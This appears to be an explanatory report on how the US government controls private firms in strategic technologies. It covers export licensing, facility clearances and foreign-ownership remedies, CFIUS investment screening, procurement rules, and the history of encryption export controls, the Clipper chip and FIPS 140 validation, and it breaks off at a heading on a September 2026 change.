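# Security screening and procurement controls on private firms in strategic technologies: encryption, satellites, semiconductors and frontier AI

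## How governments control firms that make strategic technology

Private companies make much of the encryption software, satellite equipment and computer chips that armed forces and intelligence services depend on. Governments therefore sometimes designate a commercial technology as important to national security and place special controls on it. This strategic designation can be a list, a law or an order, and it affects which firms may make, own or export the technology, or sell it to the state. The United States has treated encryption, satellites and semiconductors this way for decades. In 2026 it used some of the same powers on developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available.

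Governments control firms that make strategic technology mainly through export licensing, security clearance, investment screening and purchasing rules. Different departments run these controls under different laws, and a company can satisfy one and still fail another.

### Export licences

An American company that wants to send a product, a design file or technical help abroad first has to work out which of two sets of rules covers it. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), whose munitions list covers military items and the technical data for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. A company that cannot tell which rules apply to its product can ask the State Department for a ruling.

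Whether an item is on the US munitions list can have large financial consequences. Exporting a listed item requires a licence or a specific exemption for almost every destination, including allies, and US policy is to refuse licences for China. The item stays listed when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger system, so one listed component can allow the US government to restrict resale of the whole system. Manufacturers of listed items must register with the State Department even if they never export.

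Under the Commerce controls, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the use. The same chip may need a licence for India but not for Germany. American content does not usually bring a foreign product under the controls unless it exceeds 25 per cent of the product's value. Commerce can also require a licence for exports to a named foreign customer, or tell one exporter in an "is-informed" letter that a specified export now needs a licence.

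Both regimes also apply inside the country. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on home soil, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Letting a visiting engineer study a controlled process in a Texas factory can count, and so can a conversation about it. The Commerce Department considers the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department considers every citizenship the person holds or has held. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Export law therefore affects whom technology companies hire and who may attend their design meetings.

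### Clearing people and companies

A company that wants classified work needs two kinds of clearance, one for the staff who will see the information and one for itself. The second, called a facility clearance, is a finding about the company's ownership and management. The *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026), a review of Pentagon security rules by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, found that new firms confuse this clearance with approval of a secure building, which is a separate step.

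32 CFR part 117, the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024), sets the conditions a company must meet for access to classified information. The company must need the access for a legitimate government purpose. It must be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official responsible for insider threats need personal clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. The company must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that giving it access would be inconsistent with the national interest.

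A company cannot apply for a clearance itself; a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Some of MITRE's interviewees thought that contracting officers were too busy or too inexperienced to do this, which leaves the choice largely to the big contractors. Small firms complained that those contractors favour partners who already hold a clearance, and that a sponsored firm gives up part of its margin and may have to expose its intellectual property. These firms want easier entry, and MITRE recommended studying their complaints further, but the sponsorship rule does give contractors the power the firms describe.

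The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes the decision for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. It had 479 industrial security staff in fiscal 2025 and spent $163.2 million on the work.

DCSA publishes no average processing time for facility clearances, so it is hard to say how long one takes. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's July 2026 guide on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, collects the available figures. DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending. It receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 per cent of them as incomplete, often because of faulty ownership charts. Better data exist for individual clearances. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get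 a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret among industry staff in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Both figures cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so the average across all cases is longer.

Refusal is rare by comparison. The director of the Pentagon's hearings office told NISPPAC (2026), the joint government and industry committee on the clearance programme, that 98 per cent of individual applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Jones's figures show 24 facility clearances invalidated in fiscal 2025 and none revoked. A company with an invalidated clearance cannot win new classified contracts, but it may finish existing ones if the agency agrees. For most firms, then, the burden is delay and paperwork, and a firm with plenty of commercial customers may decide the wait is not worth it.

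Supervision after entry is less consistent. DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and documented 815 violations. Jones interprets the budget documents as showing that the agency reached about 49 per cent of the facilities due an annual assessment. Jones also reports that officials told GAO they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed.

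### Foreign owners and the ladder of remedies

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. This applies even if the foreign interest has never used that power.

Companies answer questions on Standard Form 328 about their foreign shareholders, contracts, debts and other foreign ties, and they have 30 days to report significant changes. If a company answers "yes" to any question, DCSA judges how much the tie matters, considering the size of the stake, the sensitivity of the information, the company's compliance record and the foreign country's record of espionage against American targets. According to White & Case's *FOCI Update*, DCSA also expects companies to name the foreign suppliers behind what they deliver to the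 government. In March 2026, industry members of NISPPAC protested that the form's question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that answering it could take months of internal coordination.

If foreign influence comes from something other than shares, the company may have to end a foreign loan, reduce its foreign income or separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of the business. The remedies for foreign shareholding become stricter as the owner's power over the company grows.

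| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information |
| Right to a board seat, but no effective control | Security control agreement | The owner keeps its seat; at least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director; no limit on classified access |
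| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to the most sensitive information usually needs a further finding |
| Effective ownership or control, where the owner gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the shares; no limit on classified access |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* illustrates the least restrictive arrangement with a British citizen who holds 10 per cent of the voting stock but cannot use it to elect a director. The two strictest arrangements are the voting trust, in which the foreign owner transfers title to the shares, and the proxy agreement, in which the owner transfers only the voting rights. The trustees or proxy holders must have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. The owner becomes little more than a beneficiary, although the agreement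 can require the owner's approval for major steps such as a merger or the sale of the company's assets.

The further finding in the third row is a national interest determination. It applies to what the rule calls proscribed information: Top Secret material, special access programmes, intelligence sources and methods, communications security and nuclear weapons data. Another agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear data, may have to agree. Congress has lifted the requirement for some companies whose owners come from close allies. An owner who wants the company to compete for every contract therefore has to choose between keeping a say in the business under a special security agreement and giving up voting rights.

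Under the rules, a company with an approved remedy for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) can bid like any other. But MITRE found "negative perceptions" of such companies and urged buyers to consider the remedy and the security rating rather than foreign ownership alone. It also called for a study of whether the current FOCI reviews justify their cost.

### Investment screening

Unlike a clearance review, which begins when a company seeks classified work, investment screening begins with a deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review any transaction that gives a foreign person control of an American business. It can also review minority stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. In those cases the size of the stake matters less than the rights attached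 to it: a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions.

Many filings are voluntary, but if the parties don't file, the committee may review the deal later. Filing is mandatory in some cases, including when an investor gains control or rights of this kind in a company whose critical technology would need an export licence for that investor. Adding a chip to the Commerce export controls can therefore also change which investors have to file. The committee responds to a short declaration within 30 days. A full notice can take 45 days of review and another 45 of investigation, or slightly more in extraordinary cases, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The committee can attach conditions to a deal, but only the president can block it or order a sale.

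CFIUS has no power over a purchase by a purely American buyer. It also does not normally contact a foreign owner who has held the same shares for thirty years, but that owner would appear on the company's first Standard Form 328.

### Purchasing rules

The state can also exert control as a customer. Under accreditation, an agency may buy only if the government has approved the supplier, plant or product in advance. Under exclusion, any supplier may sell to the agency unless a law or order names it. Accreditation requires every seller to pay to prove that it qualifies. Exclusion is cheaper to run, but it blocks only the firms that someone has already identified.

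Either rule gets its force from the money that the state spends. Suppose a company has annual sales *S*, makes a share *g* of them to the government and earns a profit margin *m*. Meeting a government requirement costs it *C* a year, plus *L* in profit lost on other customers, who may dislike the redesigned product or the delay. On money alone, the company complies only if

*m* × *g* × *S* > *C* + *L*.

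A hypothetical company with annual sales of $500 million and a profit margin of 20 per cent, which makes 2 per cent of its sales to the government, earns $2 million a year from that business. It would stop selling to the government rather than meet a requirement that costs $5 million. If the government accounted for 40 per cent of sales, the company would earn $40 million from that business and would pay to meet the same requirement. A government that buys little cannot do much about this by writing a stricter rule, because a stricter rule raises the cost of complying, *C*.

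In one of MITRE's cases, a space company reported that security officials had told it to build two launch pads, one for commercial payloads and one for the government's. The company answered, "We're never building two identical pads to launch the same rocket." MITRE also found that inconsistent guidance from DCSA made companies less willing to bid.

Governments can increase their influence as buyers by paying firms' compliance costs, or by extending a rule to their contractors' suppliers, including firms that have never signed a government contract. Even a military that buys little may matter to a company that wants the reputation of having it as a client. But when a government has no other supplier, refusing to buy hurts the government too.

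The Pentagon is trying to extend ownership checks to ordinary purchasing. Under a rule it proposed in May 2026, many contractors and subcontractors with only unclassified work would have to disclose their beneficial owners and foreign ties to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and accept remedies where necessary, as Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) explains. Armstrong Teasdale's *DoD's FOCI Expansion Proposal* (2026) puts the threshold at contracts above $5 million. The rule could also cover commercial contracts if a designated senior official saw a security risk in them, according to Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026).

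The idea comes from a statute for fiscal 2020 and an instruction from the Department of Defense (2024). CODSIA (2026), a council of defence industry associations, supported the proposal's aim of protecting national security in its July comments. MITRE had complained earlier that nobody had defined how to count the $5 million. Such a rule would add to *C* in the inequality above for a firm that does little business with the government, even if the firm never handled classified information.

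### One chip designer, four instruments

An imaginary company in California designs signal-processing chips and has a factory in Taiwan make them. A Dutch industrial group owns 30 per cent of the company and appoints two of its seven directors. The company has customers in Germany and India and wants a subcontract on a classified radar. A fund from Singapore is offering to invest in return for an 8 per cent stake and a board observer seat.

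Export law applies before any of these plans go further. The standard chip falls under the Commerce Department's controls. Suppose it can go to Germany without a licence but needs one for India. A version designed specially for the radar belongs on the munitions list, so the company must register with the State Department and get authorisation before it sends the layout to Taiwan. Showing that layout to the Dutch directors at a board meeting in California also counts as an export to the Netherlands. It is probably sensible to keep the two designs apart, with separate files and teams.

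The radar's main contractor agrees to sponsor the company for the classified work. From the date of DCSA's welcome email, the company has 20 days to submit its forms and 45 days to submit its key managers' investigation requests and fingerprints. Its Standard Form 328 has to cover the Dutch stake, the foreign contracts and the Taiwanese factory.

The remedy depends on the Dutch group's rights and voting power as well as the size of its 30 per cent stake. Because the group has seats on the board but no effective control, a security control agreement would normally be enough, and the company could then work even on Top Secret material. If the group had no right to a seat, a board resolution might be enough. But Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, points out that extra rights such as a veto over board decisions can call for a stronger remedy. One could also be needed if the other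 shareholders were so scattered that 30 per cent was enough to win every vote. In either case, DCSA might insist on a special security agreement, and Top Secret work would then usually need a national interest determination. Under the government-wide rule in the eCFR, the official online text of federal regulations, no remedy may hinder the company in meeting its ITAR duties.

The company has no classified access until the remedy is in place. It cannot get an interim clearance, because the conditions that Jones cites rule out unmitigated foreign ownership. In its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) aims to finish vetting within 14 days in 90 per cent of cases and to have remedies in place within 45 days on average. These targets are tied to a computer system that the agency hopes to have fully running by the end of fiscal 2027. An engineer's Secret clearance takes about five months. If the work also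 requires an accredited secure room on site, industry members of NISPPAC estimate a wait of 12 to 18 months.

CFIUS can review the Singapore fund's investment because the fund would get an observer seat, one of the rights that bring a small stake under the committee's jurisdiction. Since the radar chip would also need an export licence for Singapore, the parties have to file at least 30 days before they close the deal. They would not have to file if the fund gave up the seat and all access to technical information. The company would still have to report its new shareholder to DCSA, which may reopen the remedy now that two foreign investors hold more than a third of the shares.

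A cleared company with an approved investor can still lose a sale. If a radar programme accepts chips only from accredited plants and the company's chips come from an unaccredited factory in Taiwan, the company must find another manufacturer or drop out. It may also have to remove an excluded supplier's equipment from its own network.

If the firm drops the radar, it needs no sponsor, doesn't have to file Standard Form 328, and can ignore the purchasing rules unless a customer who sells to the government passes them on. It still needs a licence from Commerce for the Indian orders of the standard chip, and CFIUS can still review the Singapore fund's investment if the fund takes the observer seat.

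## Encryption as a controlled munition, 1976 to 2000

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects the government's own. Until the 1970s, it did most of the advanced cryptography in the United States. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department's munitions list included nearly any equipment or software that could keep information secret, so a word processor that could encrypt files fell under the same rules as missile parts. In 1980 the department told researchers they needed approval to disclose technical data on encryption to foreigners in a lecture or informal discussion, but not to publish it in the United States.

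Companies were becoming interested in encryption at the same time. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM design with a 56-bit key, for its unclassified data, and banks came to rely on it. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, and by 1986 NSA had certified more than 400 products using DES. NSA was approving commercial encryption for American buyers while also advising the State Department on which products could be exported.

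### The voluntary review of research papers

University researchers were among the first people affected by the arms rules. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at a coming symposium could expose it and the speakers to prosecution. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers so that the speakers would have the universities' legal backing. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) also describes two secrecy orders that the Patent Office placed on privately invented encryption devices. One inventor, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he revealed how his device worked. The office withdrew both orders in 1978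 after protests.

At NSA's request, the American Council on Education then set up a study group to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary scheme, an early case of a government agency asking to see private technical work before its release. An author would send a manuscript to NSA and a journal at the same time. NSA would promptly request any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, giving reasons where it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but could publish regardless of the committee's decision.

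Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step to a compulsory one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that an advisory committee of the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research, called the scheme a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission.

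These fears did not come true. By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The scheme was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council found only a few NSA requests for changes and no lasting effect on academic work. But NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could get through, because the journals were reviewing manuscripts at the same time as the agency. Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and a reviewing agency that understood the work.

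A company could find it harder than a professor to ignore an NSA request not to publish. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, according to that year's news report *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*. Xerox had shown the paper to officials while seeking an export licence for a program, and it said that NSA asked it not to publish while it was still waiting for approval. NSA said it had no record of a review. John Gilmore, who obtained the paper from one of Merkle's reviewers and circulated it, had heard that Xerox feared for its business with the agency. Xerox executives denied this.

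### What a vendor had to do

A software company that wanted to sell encryption abroad first asked the State Department for a ruling on its product. If the department transferred the product to the Commerce Department's export controls, the government reviewed it once, and the company could then sell it fairly freely without seeking approval for each export.

In 1992 mass-market software gained a fast route to the Commerce list. The Software Publishers Association had asked the president's national security adviser for more predictable rules, and the adviser told NSA to negotiate. To qualify, a product had to use one of two commercial ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key, and had to prevent users from altering the encryption. Any public key used to exchange the secret key could have at most 512 bits. The State Department then sent the vendor test data and a random key. The vendor encrypted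 the data with its product and returned the result, and if it was correct, the product moved to the Commerce list. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and described it as probably a political compromise.

Products for banking transactions could have keys of any length. The department also usually let American companies use stronger encryption in their own foreign offices, although it had never written this practice into the rules. Other vendors of strong encryption had to discuss the design with NSA, and often change it, before formally applying to the department for a licence. The licence restricted the foreign buyer to stated uses. The department could refuse a licence without giving its reasons, some of which were classified, and the vendor could not appeal to a court.

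In a June 1992 letter to the Houston Chronicle reporter Joe Abernathy, which he published as *The NSA Papers* (1992), NSA said it approved more than 90 per cent of the licence applications that the State Department referred to it. Officials also told the National Research Council that decisions took a few weeks at most. Vendors replied that they did not apply when NSA had indicated in preliminary talks that it would object, and that the officials' figure left out the time spent on those talks. Both accounts could be true, since the approval rate covered only products that had got past the preliminary talks. Delays also occurred in cases that officials had called routine, including that of a company that had been waiting more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices.

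Export rules weakened the encryption that Americans used at home, although American law never limited domestic use. About half the sales of American information technology companies were abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product cost far more than writing them. Many vendors therefore built one version that would pass export review. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada, but the version on its website, which foreigners could download, was limited to 40 bits. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that domestic customers could replace, though the committee expected that many would not. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the sale of encryption products in the United States.

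### The arithmetic of 40, 56 and 128 bits

An *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible values. An attacker who knows no flaw in the cipher can still try every key. At *r* keys a second, this takes at most 2^*n*/*r* seconds, and half that on average. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit one.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000 and tested about 830,000 keys a second. A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university workstations. In June 1997 volunteers using thousands of ordinary computers linked over the Internet found a 56-bit DES key, less than five months after the company RSA Data Security had set the challenge. In July 1998 the Electronic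 Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found another in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build and tested about 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search, 1996 computer | Full search, 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

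The 1998 machine cost about three times as much as the student's computer and ran about 100,000 times faster, because its chips were designed only to test DES keys. A student could therefore break 40-bit encryption, and a moderately funded organisation could break 56-bit encryption. No plausible improvement in hardware would make a full search of 128-bit keys possible.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES, the first marketed by a major company. Officials feared that widespread use of such telephones would defeat lawful wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The government would be able to recover the key, an arrangement known as key escrow.

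1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a secret key of its own. Two government agencies each kept one part of that key, and neither part was of any use alone.
2. When two people began a secure call, their telephones agreed on a new key for that call.
3. Each chip sent an access field along with the encrypted call. The field contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's secret key, together with the serial number and a short checksum. A further key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole field.
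4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap used the common key to read the serial number. They then obtained the two parts of the chip's secret key from the agencies, recovered the key for the call and decrypted it.

The Clipper standard was voluntary, and the administration hoped that federal purchases would establish it in the wider market. The National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it received opposed the plan. Federal agencies could then specify Clipper instead of DES when they bought encrypted telephones, and AT&T put the chip in its own model. In 1995 the Pentagon ordered 750,000 Fortezza cards, a related device, for its message system.

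Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in 1994. A receiving chip would decrypt a message only if the access field had a valid checksum, but the checksum had only 16 bits, so a random field had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze fed random fields to a prototype card until it accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. A sender could attach such a field to a real message, and the recipient could read the message normally while the police recovered nothing useful. The delay made the method impractical for telephone calls but not for sending files. A simpler way to evade the system was to encrypt a message with another cipher before it reached the chip.

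Private buyers had little reason to want Clipper even without the flaw. DES telephones already protected calls, and no government agency held their keys. Clipper's cipher was classified, so outside experts could not freely examine it, and the design needed special hardware at a time when encryption was moving into ordinary software. Landau, Kent and colleagues reported in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (1994) that critics considered the scheme a large step towards Big Brother. Foreign customers would also have had to trust American agencies with the keys. Federal orders could support production of the chip, but a manufacturer with mostly private customers stood to lose more business from those customers than it could gain from the government.

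The administration next tried to use export licences to get companies to adopt key escrow. In 1995 it offered easier export for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held a copy of the keys. In July 1996 Vice President Al Gore made looser controls conditional on industry accepting escrow, according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*. That October the White House offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they introduced escrow within two years. The EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive* dismissed the offer as no serious change.

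### Source code and the First Amendment

The controls also raised the question of whether a program is a product or a form of speech. In the mid-1990s the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed source code, the human-readable text of programs. The department allowed the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code. The National Research Council saw some logic in the distinction, since an adversary would have to type in the printed code and could make mistakes, but thought that applying the rules this strictly looked "manifestly ridiculous".

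The mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought the main constitutional challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the code, his paper about it or his instructions in English. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court, first against the arms rules and then against the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

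In May 1999, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express exact ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code is different because it can control a machine. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection just because it also has a function. She concluded that a licence requirement for speech must have strict safeguards: a short fixed deadline, prompt court review, and a duty on the government to go to court and justify any ban. The Commerce rules set a 90-day deadline, but it lapsed if officials referred an application to the president, and courts could not review the final decision.

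The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covered source code as cryptographers use it and left open the status of object code, the compiled form that computers run and companies mostly sell. According to Internet Library, Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but found merit in the dissent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. A district judge dismissed what remained of the suit in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's work.

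In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Middle Tennessee State University's article on *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* still treats the 1997 district court decision as the leading case. American courts have given considerable support to the view that source code is speech, but they have not held that the government may never require licenses for software exports.

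### From the munitions list to licence exception ENC

The National Research Council's *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) recommended that the government progressively relax the controls but not abolish them. It argued that products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export and that approved companies should be able to buy stronger products quickly. It also favoured allowing exports of products with longer keys if their users agreed to give the American government access to decoded information.

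At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved all encryption except military designs from the munitions list to Commerce Department controls. However, FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* noted that the new review process gave the FBI and NSA an effective veto. Encryption software also could not use several exemptions that Commerce allowed for other software, and posting it on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export.

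The larger concessions began in 1998, when the government allowed exports of 56-bit products to all but seven countries after a single technical review and stopped asking for escrow plans, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. In September 1999 it announced that it would allow exports of products with keys of any length to most customers on the same terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The rules of January 2000 put this into effect. Companies could sell "retail" products to almost anyone after review, including foreign governments, but still needed a licence to sell other products to those governments. People could post publicly available source code online if they notified the authorities.

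Most encryption exports today use licence exception ENC, a descendant of those rules. The exception does not cover embargoed countries. Makers of ordinary products classify them without waiting for approval and in some cases send Commerce a yearly list. For more sensitive items, such as some chips and development kits, companies must ask Commerce for a classification and wait 30 days. The most strictly controlled group includes high-capacity network equipment and non-public source code. Companies must report sales of these items twice a year and need a licence to sell them to government buyers outside a list of mostly allied countries. In 2021 Commerce stopped requiring notice for most public source code and yearly reports for many mass-market products.

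### Whether the controls failed

The usual view is that the controls failed because anyone can copy software. One disk taken abroad can supply any number of users. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and another person posted it on the Internet. Federal investigators began investigating Zimmermann for possible export violations in 1993 and closed the case without charges in January 1996. By then PGP was among the most widely used programs of its kind. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and it judged the foreign ones to be about as good as the American ones. Major powers had their own ciphers and did not need American software.

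But senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to lose access to foreign communications eventually and wanted only to delay the loss. How many people used strong encryption therefore mattered more than whether it was available. NSA would have lost far more access if a popular browser or operating system had switched on strong encryption by default than it did from a few foreign copies of PGP. A study by the Commerce Department and NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer, and American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales. Trusted Information Systems had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products in its survey, and when the Council's committee read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign ones, it found serious weaknesses in how they handled keys. The committee concluded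 that the controls had helped to delay the spread of strong encryption, and the 40-bit versions of Netscape and Windows are good evidence for this.

It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Few Americans used encryption in the mid-1990s either, though they could legally use any strength, and the committee attributed this partly to the controls and partly to general indifference to security. Indifference seems to have played a large role, since web browsers loaded most pages without encryption until about 2017, long after the controls had ceased to matter for such products. The controls probably did more to weaken the encryption people already had than to stop others from adopting it. Weaker encryption still helped NSA, which could presumably search 40-bit keys much faster than a student could, but the value of the intelligence it gained is not public.

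Estimates of the commercial cost vary widely. One industry group cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered a few hundred million dollars a year a reasonable minimum. The policy continued to weaken security after it ended, because many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys for compatibility. In 2015, researchers showed in two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that an eavesdropper could force modern browsers to fall back on 512-bit keys, the limit from the 1992 agreement.

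## Tested encryption as a condition of sale to government

After 2000 the United States no longer restricted most encryption exports, and few private buyers had wanted the Clipper chip. The government still controlled the encryption it bought. A federal agency that encrypts sensitive unclassified information must use a cryptographic module that the government has validated under Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140). Companies can still sell unvalidated encryption to anyone else.

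The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of the standard in 1994. A 2002 law ended agencies' power to waive it, and NIST treats data protected by unvalidated encryption as unencrypted. A module is the hardware or software that performs the encryption and handles the keys, such as a chip in a disk drive or a library in a phone's operating system. Many companies avoid the testing by building another firm's validated module into their products.

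### From laboratory to certificate

The vendor chooses one of four security levels. Most ordinary software needs only the first.

| Level | Main protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and self-tests, with no special physical security |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and checks on each operator's role |
| 3 | Strong resistance to intrusion, erasure of keys if someone opens the device, and checks on each operator's identity |
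| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The vendor then hires an accredited private laboratory. It first checks that each algorithm gives the right answers. Passing earns a separate algorithm certificate, but NIST warned in 2008 that this certificate alone does not satisfy the standard. The laboratory must also examine how the whole module creates, stores and erases keys, who can operate it and what happens when a self-test fails. The current version, FIPS 140-3, adds tests at the higher levels for attacks that leave the device intact, according to Encryption Consulting. One such attack infers a key from the device's power consumption.

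The laboratory sends its report and a draft certificate to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which run the validation programme together. According to NIST's *IUT List*, a public list of modules under test, the programme has no detailed information about a module until it receives this submission. The laboratory pays a fee, and a government reviewer reads the report and sends back questions. After the laboratory and the vendor answer them, the programme issues a numbered certificate, normally valid for five years, and adds the module to a public list. NIST had reached certificate number 5558 by 20 October 2026.

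A certificate covers the module and does not clear the company that made it. A 2018 entry in NIST's *Archived Notices* describes a long history of validating modules from any country or company. Congress had just restricted federal purchases from several Chinese firms, including the camera maker Hikvision. A Hikvision module was nevertheless under review in November 2026, though a certificate would not lift the purchasing restrictions.

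According to NIST's early figures, laboratories found security flaws in about half of the first 164 modules they examined, and in about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. But the laboratories check modules against the standard, so they can miss flaws that the prescribed tests do not cover.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The programme began accepting FIPS 140-3 modules for review in 2022. By February 2024 it had finished only 19, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, and it offered provisional validation to modules submitted before 2024. Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in government review in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. To shorten the queue, the programme planned to review only parts of some simpler modules. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the queue would have been much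 shorter if the programme had not recently lost staff.

Most of the delay in the government stage came before anyone had read the test report. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security chip shows that this stage began in May 2025 and lasted 377 days, including 329 spent waiting for a reviewer. sec-certs shows a similar history for an Intel module, which waited for 250 of its 341 days.

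The wait now seems much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 26 November 2026 contained 181 modules, but only 13 were waiting for a review to start, nine of them for less than 30 days. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had waited 11 to 16 months, possibly because a review cannot begin until the laboratory has paid the fee. Another 69 modules were under review, and 51 were waiting for their laboratories to answer questions.

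These figures do not give an average for the whole process, because the list dates only a module's current stage. One recent case suggests that the government's part takes more than six months. Archer's (2026) *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* announced that SafeLogic had submitted a module with quantum-resistant algorithms on 19 May. The module was still in the question stage on 26 November. Preparation and laboratory testing take additional time. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimated that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs $200,000 or more, though it assumed a queue of nearly two years.

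A $200,000 validation costs $40,000 a year over the life of a five-year certificate. A company with a 20 per cent profit margin would recover this from $200,000 a year in federal sales, if it lost no other business. A large supplier can therefore afford to comply, and a smaller one can license a validated module. A company that changes its product often may lose more money waiting for validation than it spends on the fee.

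### The change of September 2026

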